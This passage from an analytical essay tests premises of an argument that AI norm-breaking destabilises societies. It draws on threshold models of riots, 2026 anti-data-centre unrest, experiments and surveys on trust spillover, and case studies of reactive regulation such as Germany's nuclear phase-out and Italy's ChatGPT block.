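These effects are real but small, and a slightly colder feeling is far from a boycott, let alone a riot. They also complicate Leibo and colleagues' proposal that each community should have AI systems fitted to its norms. Such systems would offend their users less often, but they might drive communities further apart if fitting a community's norms includes agreeing with its politics.

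### How small disputes spread

Whether a grievance becomes a conflict depends on how people respond to one another as well as on how angry each of them is. The standard account is the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined in before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 will wait until 50 people are rioting.

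Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper might describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens who saw one person break a window.

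More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, where x is the share of the crowd already taking part. If r(t) is the share taking part at time t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread, is just under 12.2, about six people end up rioting. When it is slightly larger, nearly everyone does, although the average threshold hasn't changed.

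Forecasters therefore can't tell whether an incident will lead to conflict just from an opinion poll that reports average anger about AI. They would also need to know how many people are ready to act early and who can see them do it. Similarly, a large protest doesn't necessarily mean there is a large grievance. An insulting reply from a chatbot might pass unnoticed in one city and cause weeks of unrest in another where people are, on average, no angrier.

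One can still predict that some incidents will spread. If a company releases the same offensive system in 100 communities, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of serious unrest, the chance of serious unrest in at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but the calculation suggests how premise 2 could be true as a general tendency even if nearly every breach leads to no serious unrest.

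The model omits much about real people, who pay more attention to their friends than to strangers, change their minds, and go home when the police arrive. The crowd of 100 is also unusually sensitive to small changes, since each threshold belongs to exactly one person. If one outsider joined the first vandal, the whole riot would start again. Social media may supply such outsiders, because people can now watch what others do in distant places, and fake accounts can make a movement look larger than it is.

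### Unrest over AI in 2026

There has been plenty of open conflict over AI in 2026, especially over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard* (2026) cites one tracker's count of at least 268 local opposition groups in 37 American states, and another's estimate that organised opposition had led to at least $156 billion of construction being cancelled. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that by September police were arresting residents at public meetings and local officials were receiving threats.

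Some of the conflict has been violent. On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning land for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. On 10 April, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old at the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people in it. He has pleaded not guilty. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines such violence for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (Exame,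 2026), a Brazilian report on that study, both attacks meet the think tank's definition of terrorism, but neither killed anyone and there is no sign of a coordinated campaign.

Anti-AI violence is easy to overcount. Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two people over a shot from a car near Altman's home. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) treats this as a second attack, but police booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm. A Swiss report, cash.ch's *Gewalt gegen Persönlichkeiten der KI-Branche*, says it is unclear whether they were aiming at Altman. Threats are far more common than attacks. ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, an Israeli report on a CNN investigation, says that police in dozens of places responded to more than 100 calls in a year about threats connected with data centres, and that almost none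 of the threats led to violence.

Little of this unrest is about how AI systems behave. In a Gallup poll that Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area. The opponents' reasons appear in Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*:

| Reason for opposing a local data centre | Share of opponents |
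|---|---|
| Use of resources such as water, power and forest | 50% |
| Quality of life, including traffic and property values | 22% |
| Noise, air, water and other pollution | 16% |
| Dislike or distrust of AI | 14% |
| AI replacing human workers | 12% |

About one in five also mentioned higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. At most 26 per cent of opponents, then, gave a reason that concerns AI itself, and people can distrust AI without having encountered a chatbot that behaved badly. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, later found that the share of Americans who think data centres are bad for the environment and for energy costs has risen since January.

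European protesters have similar complaints. Police in Amsterdam arrested between 150 and 200 people at a Microsoft building site, where the group that had called the protest was objecting to fossil fuels, gas prices and an overloaded power grid that was delaying new housing (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*). A steelworks that used as much electricity might have provoked much the same protest. But the group also wanted people to decide democratically what AI is used for, a demand few would make about steel.

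The attack on Altman's home is different, because its apparent motive did concern what AI systems might do. cash.ch reports that the suspect's manifesto referred to humanity's "imminent extinction". He seems to have feared future systems that escape control, rather than any norm-breaking by a current system. AI safety groups reject such violence. Before the attack, the suspect had asked on an online channel of the campaign group Stop AI whether he could talk about violence there. The moderators told him they would ban him if he did, and he didn't return.

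In September, vandals damaged an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). According to a Russian report, *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the attack took place in Montreal and hit two offices, one of which belonged to Mila, the research institute where Leibo's co-author Manfred Diaz works. Targeting a research institute suggests hostility to AI in general, although the slogan was specifically about data centres.

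None of these conflicts began with an AI system breaking the norms of its setting, so they do little to support premise 2, though they may still matter to it. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article on AI and political violence, argues that AI is creating the kind of conditions that have historically preceded such violence, in part by reordering labour markets. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a passage from it on economic grievance, about who bears the costs of AI and who captures the gains. In Granovetter's terms, someone who is already angry about an electricity bill or a lost job may need to see fewer people protest before joining a protest about a chatbot, and there are now hundreds of organised groups for such a person to join.

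Some replies to opponents of data centres seem likely to alienate them. Mother Jones quotes the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah, calling his opponents "proxies for the Chinese government". According to Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?*, Trump warned that communities which reject data centres would end up "backwards and poor", although opposition is unusually bipartisan. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, objects that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition as a possible threat to national security. She would prefer that the authorities look narrowly for signs of violent intent and respond to the public's legitimate complaints. Her proposal is close to what Leibo and colleagues mean by keeping the losers engaged.

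### Disputes over whether AI systems are conscious

People may also come into conflict over whether AI systems are conscious, even when the systems behave well. In November 2024 Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, warned of "social ruptures" between people who believe AI systems are conscious and people who think this is an illusion. If a company shuts down a companion chatbot, one of its users may feel the company has killed a friend, while the user's brother thinks it has only discontinued a product. Each may think the other is making a terrible moral mistake. The more considerate the chatbot was, the more strongly the user is likely to believe it was conscious.

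Birch is concerned with what people owe AI systems, while premise 2 is about how AI systems treat people. The two overlap when designers decide what a chatbot should say about itself. Leibo and colleagues mention that companies often train chatbots never to claim feelings or preferences. If many people came to believe chatbots have feelings, they would see this training as forcing the systems to lie. If companies stopped this training, other people would accuse them of deceiving lonely customers. Leibo and colleagues also think whether an AI system belongs to a political community depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member, so better evidence about how the systems work might not settle the argument.

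### From conflict to destabilisation

Even bitter conflict need not destabilise a society. Leibo and colleagues themselves cite the anthropologist Joseph Tainter and the psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols for the view that even a good deal of malice between parts of a society does not bring collapse unless its institutions also fail more broadly. A society can hold together if the people who lose a decision still regard the system that made it as legitimate, or cannot escape its authority. In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues add self-interest and habit as reasons people keep obeying rules they dislike.

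The institutions involved in the cases so far have mostly held up. Dutch institutions failed the parents for years, but a parliamentary inquiry exposed the failure, and an election was held on schedule two months after the government resigned. In the United States, disputes over data centres have gone through the usual political channels. Engadget reports that Monterey Park, California, has banned new data centres, legislators in New York have proposed a three-year moratorium, and the governor of Maine vetoed a temporary ban. Each side has won some of these decisions, which gives both a reason to keep using those channels.

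But institutions can also fail because of conflict. If councillors who receive death threats resign, or vote as the threats demand, a dispute over land has damaged the body meant to settle it. ynet reports that the threats have already taken up hundreds of hours of police time and frightened public officials. The danger is greater where institutions are already weak or take part in the violence, as the army did in Myanmar after hatred of the Rohingya minority had spread on Facebook. To argue from premise 2 to a catastrophe caused by conflict itself, one would therefore have to show that disputes over AI can break working courts, councils and elections, or that they will reach countries where these are already failing.

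## Whether one system's failure lowers public trust in AI generally

Premise 3 of the instability argument is that AI systems lower public trust when they break norms. If only the offending company lost trust, its rivals would gain some customers and little else would change. The premise matters to the governance of advanced AI only if one system's failure also lowers trust in other systems or in the people who oversee them.

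Suppose a widow writes to her bank to close her late husband's account, and the bank's chatbot replies with a joke. She will probably stop trusting that chatbot. She might also lose trust in the bank, the company that supplied its model, AI as a whole, or the regulator that lets banks use it, but she could lose trust in one without losing it in the others. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in automation generally and then, after using a chatbot, their trust in that chatbot. On average, the chatbot scored 3.85 and automation 3.57. The paper treats the difference as trust gained through use, but the two questions were about different things, and people may trust a particular machine they have encountered more than machines in general.

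Trust also differs from use. A customer who distrusts her bank's chatbot may keep using it because the bank has closed her local branch. Researchers don't always separate the two. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, quotes a definition of trust that includes people's willingness to accept AI and share tasks with it. Under that definition, someone who merely tolerates AI could be counted as trusting it.

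Trustworthiness depends on the system, not on what anyone thinks of it. If the bank repairs the chatbot that evening and tells nobody, the chatbot is more trustworthy than it was that morning, but the widow has no reason to trust it.

### Experiments on spillover

Call the effect of one system's failure on trust in another "spillover". For two systems A and B,

spillover = (average trust in B after A fails) − (average trust in B when A has not failed),

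and premise 3 needs the result to be negative. Researchers can measure it by telling one group of people about A's failure, telling a similar group nothing of the kind, and asking both about B.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known early work on how people react to failing algorithms, measured trust in the algorithm that failed, not in other algorithms. It found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it forecast better than the human.

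*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people generalise more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. It reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people in total, mostly on failures in government services. In one study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person for the second group, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two further studies with different articles, one on a sample matched to the American population and one on people with a background in technology, also found gaps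 of about half a point.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans. In a study of 403 people, they told some participants that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. This information reduced the gap between algorithm and person from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. The gap also disappeared in another study when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

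These studies compare failures by algorithms with failures by people, though, not with the absence of failure, so they don't measure the size of the spillover. Participants might already have expected a benefits algorithm to make many mistakes. The result about contractors counts against this explanation, since a general dislike of algorithms should persist even when people learn that algorithms differ, but it doesn't measure how far trust fell. Also, a wrong calculation is usually an error rather than a breach of a norm, and premise 3 is about breaches.

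In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to behave immorally. The misconduct raised the average rating of chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93, and of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly.

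In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61 after the misconduct, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It concerns how much one case counts, because even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally. It may be partly reasonable, since people already know a great deal about humans and one more dishonest human assistant adds little to that knowledge.

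The study by Manoli and colleagues is the best evidence for premise 3, and it shows a spillover of about one point on a seven-point scale. However, they measured moral judgements, not trust, and did so minutes after people had read a made-up story. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a month. The breach in the story, sabotaging one's employer, is also much worse than a more typical breach, such as telling a tasteless joke.

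### Why spillover may be smaller outside the laboratory

People apply only part of what they learn about an AI system in one task to the next, even when they keep using the same system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people corrected grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images with a simulated AI system whose accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher that someone estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Even less would probably carry over to another company's system, though the experiment didn't test that.

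Biswas and colleagues also found that participants revised their beliefs about half as much as an ideal reasoner would using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence. Suppose a user's confidence in a system is equivalent to having seen ten answers, eight of them right, so the user expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time. If it then gets five answers wrong in a row, Bayes' rule gives an expected accuracy of 8/(10 + 5), or 53 per cent. A user who revises half as much still expects about 67 per cent.

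That seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which a few visible errors reduce trust disproportionately. The kind of failure may explain some of the difference. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reprints the abstract of a study that found people infer too much from an AI system's failures on tasks that humans find easy. Basic tact is easy for most people; almost any bank clerk, for example, would know not to joke with a widow about her husband's death. If the finding extends from accuracy to manners, breaches of norms could damage trust more than most technical errors.

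Other results give less support to the idea that one system's failure lowers trust in AI generally. In a forecasting experiment by Tse, Hanaki and Mao, participants who had no practice stage relied about equally on algorithms that performed well and algorithms that performed badly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that errors can increase trust in an algorithm if people think it can learn from them. However, Biswas and colleagues report that Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found, in *One Bad Apple*, that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

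### What the surveys show

Large surveys cover real AI systems, but they measure trust in different things. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. KPMG, a consultancy, and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and could compare the results for 17 of those countries with results from 2022. Edelman, a public relations firm, asks people in more than 20 countries for its Trust Barometer how much they trust companies in each industry to do what is right. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries by CARMA,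 a media-analysis firm.

| Survey | Answer counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |
| Gallup and Bentley, United States | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" with AI | 21% (2023) | 31% (2025) |
| KPMG and Melbourne, 17 countries | See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024–25) |
| Edelman, worldwide | Trust AI companies | 61% (2019) | 53% (2024) |
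| CARMA, 19 countries | Trust AI | 26% (2025) | 30% (2026) |

Public attitudes to AI show no single trend. Over much the same period, Americans became both more worried about AI and more willing to trust businesses with it. CARMA found a far lower level of trust than KPMG, probably more because the surveys differed in wording and choice of countries than because trust collapsed between them.

None of these changes can be tied to a particular incident, because the surveys are usually a year or more apart and a lot happened in between. But nearly all of the increase in Pew's figures came between December 2022, when 38 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited, and August 2023, when 52 per cent were. During those months, after the release of ChatGPT, many people tried a chatbot for the first time and prominent researchers warned of extinction. The figure then barely changed, at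 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, despite Google's embarrassment in February 2024 over Gemini's pictures of people. *Invisible AI*, an article by the marketing firm DEJAN, puts concern at 52 per cent among American adults, and at 55 per cent among those under 30 in June 2026, the first majority in that age group.

Some attitudes improved despite the incidents. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and scored how warmly each answer portrayed AI. Warmth rose by 41 per cent between May 2023 and August 2024, a period that includes the Gemini affair. In CARMA's study, public trust rose while its measure of trust in press coverage of AI fell from 35 to 26 per cent. If scandals lowered trust mainly through the news, one would expect both to fall.

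People can also distrust AI when no system has failed. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read news of scientific advances and found that they trusted advances involving AI less than others. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, an article on the findings, attributes the mistrust to emotions such as fear and to doubts about whether society will benefit. AllMind AI's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows*, which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, more than three times the number in 2022. It also reports that more than half of the people surveyed feel nervous about AI products. But their worries centre on jobs, the economy, elections and relationships, and people can have these worries without having heard of any incident.

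Self-driving cars provide a better test. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and days later a Tesla driver died in California while using the car's driver-assistance system. In American Automobile Association surveys, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, and was still 71 per cent early the next year. The surveys had no comparison group, but the short interval between the first two makes the crashes the likely cause. Two deaths seem to have reduced trust in self-driving cars for most of a year, including those made by companies not involved in either crash. The same may not be true of non-fatal failures, however, and fear of riding in a driverless car is not the same as distrust of chatbots or of AI in general.

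### Using what one distrusts

AI use has grown quickly even though many people do not trust it. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with the 800 million it claimed for ChatGPT in October 2025. In the survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 per cent of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. A Quinnipiac poll also found rising use and low trust in the United States, according to AllMind AI's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*.

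People can act on advice they doubt. In a small pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a chatbot gave some bad advice about computer security. One participant followed advice they doubted, while another said their trust was "shattered" and stopped believing the chatbot. People who distrust AI can also be persuaded by it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Among those whose trust in AI was well below average, belief in the theory fell 11.3 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group.

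Rising use may hide discontent, because users who distrust AI can also act on that distrust as voters, employees and neighbours. An office worker who has to use a chatbot she distrusts can't punish its maker by leaving, so she has more reason to support a politician who promises to punish it. These figures would come close to refuting premise 3 only if lost trust mattered solely because people stopped using AI.

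Avoiding AI can also cost people money. Longoni and colleagues asked 201 people who had or were expecting children how likely they would be to apply for family benefits if they needed them. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely, people who had read about an algorithm's failure averaged 3.97, compared with 2.93 for those who had read about an official's failure. These are only stated intentions, but a family that doesn't apply loses money it is entitled to.

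### When distrust is useful

Losing trust in AI is sometimes an improvement, although Premise 3 treats it as damage. Afroogh and colleagues point out that the wrong level of trust leads people to misuse or neglect a technology, and Cheng and colleagues warn that excessive trust can hide harm AI systems are already doing. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and its users become more careful, they have learned something true about its reliability.

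Spillover can be justified. Longoni and colleagues regard it as probably unwarranted in their studies, because government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately. Today's chatbots are less separate, since many products run on a handful of models, which companies train in similar ways on similar text. A failure in one is therefore evidence about others. Someone who hears about the bank's chatbot has good reason to be warier of an insurer's chatbot that runs on the same model.

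Public trust is most useful when it matches how trustworthy each system is, so spillover is harmful when people lose trust in other systems regardless of how they differ from the one that failed. If the public blames every AI company for one company's carelessness, careful companies gain little from being careful, though they have a reason to watch their competitors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect all of their plants, because they expected another accident at any one of them to discredit the whole industry.

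### Trust in products and trust in institutions

Public trust in AI regulators may matter more for coordinated governance than public trust in AI itself. The same chatbot scandal could have different effects in two countries. In the first, a regulator investigates, publishes its findings and fines the company, and most people believe its account. In the second, people assume the regulator works for the company. People in both countries may distrust the chatbot equally, but only those in the second will doubt the next safety rule or the next assurance that a model has passed its tests.

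People can distrust AI and still support governing it. In the survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 70 per cent of people thought that AI needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. Those who favour regulation want institutions to do more, which is a problem for premise 3 if "public trust" means trust in products.

An AI system's failure is more dangerous when it discredits an institution. The Dutch benefits scandal did this, although officials and the law did more of the damage than the algorithm. Longoni and colleagues provide some experimental evidence. They told 200 people that an algorithm or a person had failed in monitoring child abuse for a Pennsylvania police department, then asked how much they would trust a Rhode Island department that used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department using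 an algorithm and 4.02 for the one using a person. This is the largest gap in any of their studies, but again nobody rated the second department without first hearing of a failure, so the gap may partly reflect a dislike of using algorithms for such work at all. The police were also using the system, not regulating it. Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues measured trust in a regulator, which is the trust governments will need to agree on rules for AI and have people accept them.

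## When public backlash produces counterproductive regulation

Premise 4 of the instability argument is that conflict and distrust provoke counterproductive regulation. Public anger often leads to new rules, but some of those rules work well. Leibo and colleagues don't give an example of a counterproductive response to AI or explain how to recognise one. A clear standard matters because most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would bind, and companies often call a rule counterproductive when they simply dislike it.

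### Three tests

A regulation counts as counterproductive if it fails a harm test, a cost test or a lock-in test.

Suppose H is the harm without the rule, H′ is the harm with it, and C is the rule's total cost, all in the same units. The rule fails the harm test if it makes the harm worse (H′ > H), and the cost test if it costs more than the harm it prevents (C > H − H′). It fails the lock-in test if it makes a better rule harder to pass later. If the better rule would be worth B, and the present rule lowers the probability of getting it from p to q, the expected loss is (p − q)B.

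Suppose a rule prevents 10 units of harm and costs 4, for a net gain of 6. If it also cuts the chance of passing a later rule worth 100 units from 50 to 40 per cent, perhaps because legislators think they have dealt with the problem, the expected loss is 10, and the country would have done better to wait. The instability argument depends most on the lock-in test because the argument is about whether today's quarrels will hinder the governance of more advanced AI, so a rule that merely wastes money does little to support premise 5.

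H is what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can observe it and every verdict relies on an estimate. A bad rule also supports premise 4 only if public anger helped to produce it, since regulators can make mistakes when nobody is angry.

### How alarm becomes law

Public alarm often doesn't match the physical harm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues compare news of a danger to a signal. Journalists, scientists, officials and neighbours strengthen or weaken parts of it as they pass it on. People then act on what they have heard, which can cause further losses. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and doctors found contamination in about 250, but more than 100,000 queued for tests, and hotels in other cities turned away guests from Goiânia.

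Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) explains how alarm can feed on itself. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. When one person voices a fear, others take it as evidence and repeat it, which makes examples easier to think of. Those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. They argue that the evidence of harm to residents was weak, but that the alarm helped bring about Superfund, an expensive 1980 American law for cleaning up such sites. They accept that a cascade can also spread a justified fear, so their theory helps explain why legislators sometimes act fast without showing whether the resulting laws are bad.

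When legislators act in a hurry, what they pass depends on which proposals they have ready. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful to a particular place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the following year. Most chatbot mistakes are not focusing events, because the harm is small and scattered, but a few have come close.

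### Nuclear power, modified crops and thalidomide

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut almost half of its reactors at once and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Their 2019 working paper gave a higher estimate of about $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an early version that attributed over 70 per cent of the cost to 1,100 excess deaths a year.

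A rough calculation suggests that the reactors would have to be much more dangerous than the historical accident rate implies to justify the closures. If a serious accident costs €200 billion, close to the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, the closures would have to prevent one every 25 to 67 years to break even. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the same rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have had one in about 440 years. The calculation ignores the value of no longer living in fear of an accident, but Germans would have to value that at billions of euros a year to make up the difference. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the danger to think the policy worthwhile.

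The phase-out therefore very probably fails the cost test. Whether it fails the harm test depends on how its aim is defined. Closing reactors can't have made a German nuclear accident more likely, but if the aim was to protect people from the dangers of power generation, the closures increased those dangers. The phase-out was also hard to reverse. When Russian gas ran short in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors going only until April 2023. Backlash doesn't explain the whole policy, because it mostly restored and sped up an older plan. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to phasing out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima.

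European restrictions on genetically modified crops are a better example of lock-in. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Many Europeans had little faith in official assurances about food, because British ministers had insisted that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) pooled 147 studies from around the world and found that modified crops raised yields by 22 per cent on average and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent. European farmers would probably have gained less, because the benefits were greater in developing countries. Still, a policy meant partly to protect the environment seems to have kept out some crops that need less spraying.

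The restrictions outlasted the alarm. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that a 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covered crops made with newer gene-editing methods, even when the changes were small enough to have arisen naturally. The European Commission proposed lighter rules for many of these plants in 2023, but negotiators reached a provisional deal only in December 2025. One defence of the restrictions is that many Europeans didn't want to eat modified food. Yields and pesticide use don't measure the value of respecting that wish, though labelling could have met much of it without a halt to approvals.

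The backlash against thalidomide led to much better regulation in the United States. Doctors in dozens of countries had given the drug to pregnant women for nausea, and around 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking its maker for better evidence. In 1962 Congress passed a law that required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled studies before selling it. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved under the old rules, it found 1,051 ineffective.

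The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law cost patients more than it saved them, because the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half. But part of the decline had started before 1962, and few people now want to abolish the requirement to prove effectiveness. The law also owed much to luck. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on his bill since before the scandal, mainly because he was concerned about drug prices. Outrage over thalidomide got a good law passed, but that law would have done little to prevent the disaster, because the problem with thalidomide was safety rather than effectiveness.

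The 1962 law required evidence, so the FDA could approve or refuse each drug based on how good its evidence was. The German and European rules mostly stopped a technology regardless of what people later learned about it. This may explain much of the difference in outcomes. But these cases are famous partly because they went so well or so badly, and ordinary reactive rules probably fall somewhere in between.

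### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against the chatbot, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). OpenAI then closed the service to people in Italy. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, set out the terms for ending the block. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, when the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI had agreed to give users more transparency and rights.

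The most dramatic estimate of the harm the block caused is out of date. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covered only releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of the same users' work showed no significant change.

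Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on how much users produced or how good it was. Less experienced programmers did better without it. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to code whose faults they couldn't recognise, or that the chatbot had been distracting them. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Other AI coding tools remained available throughout, so the study measures the effect of losing one product, not AI assistance in general.

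Losing ChatGPT seems to have affected financial analysts more. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block, and forecasts became less accurate. An earlier working paper (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 per cent. A gap that large seems implausible as the effect of losing a four-month-old chatbot for four weeks, and other differences between the two groups of firms may explain part of it.

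The block also had benefits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with prompting OpenAI to add a new privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. Some Italians got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, on the first working day. But nothing suggests that the block made people's data less safe than before or later rules harder to pass, so it seems to pass the harm and lock-in tests. The cost test can't be settled without putting a price on privacy.

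Even if the block had failed every test, it would be weak evidence for premise 4, because the Garante was applying an existing privacy law after a data fault, with little public outcry. Much of the anger came afterwards, from Italian developers who had lost a tool they used every day.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

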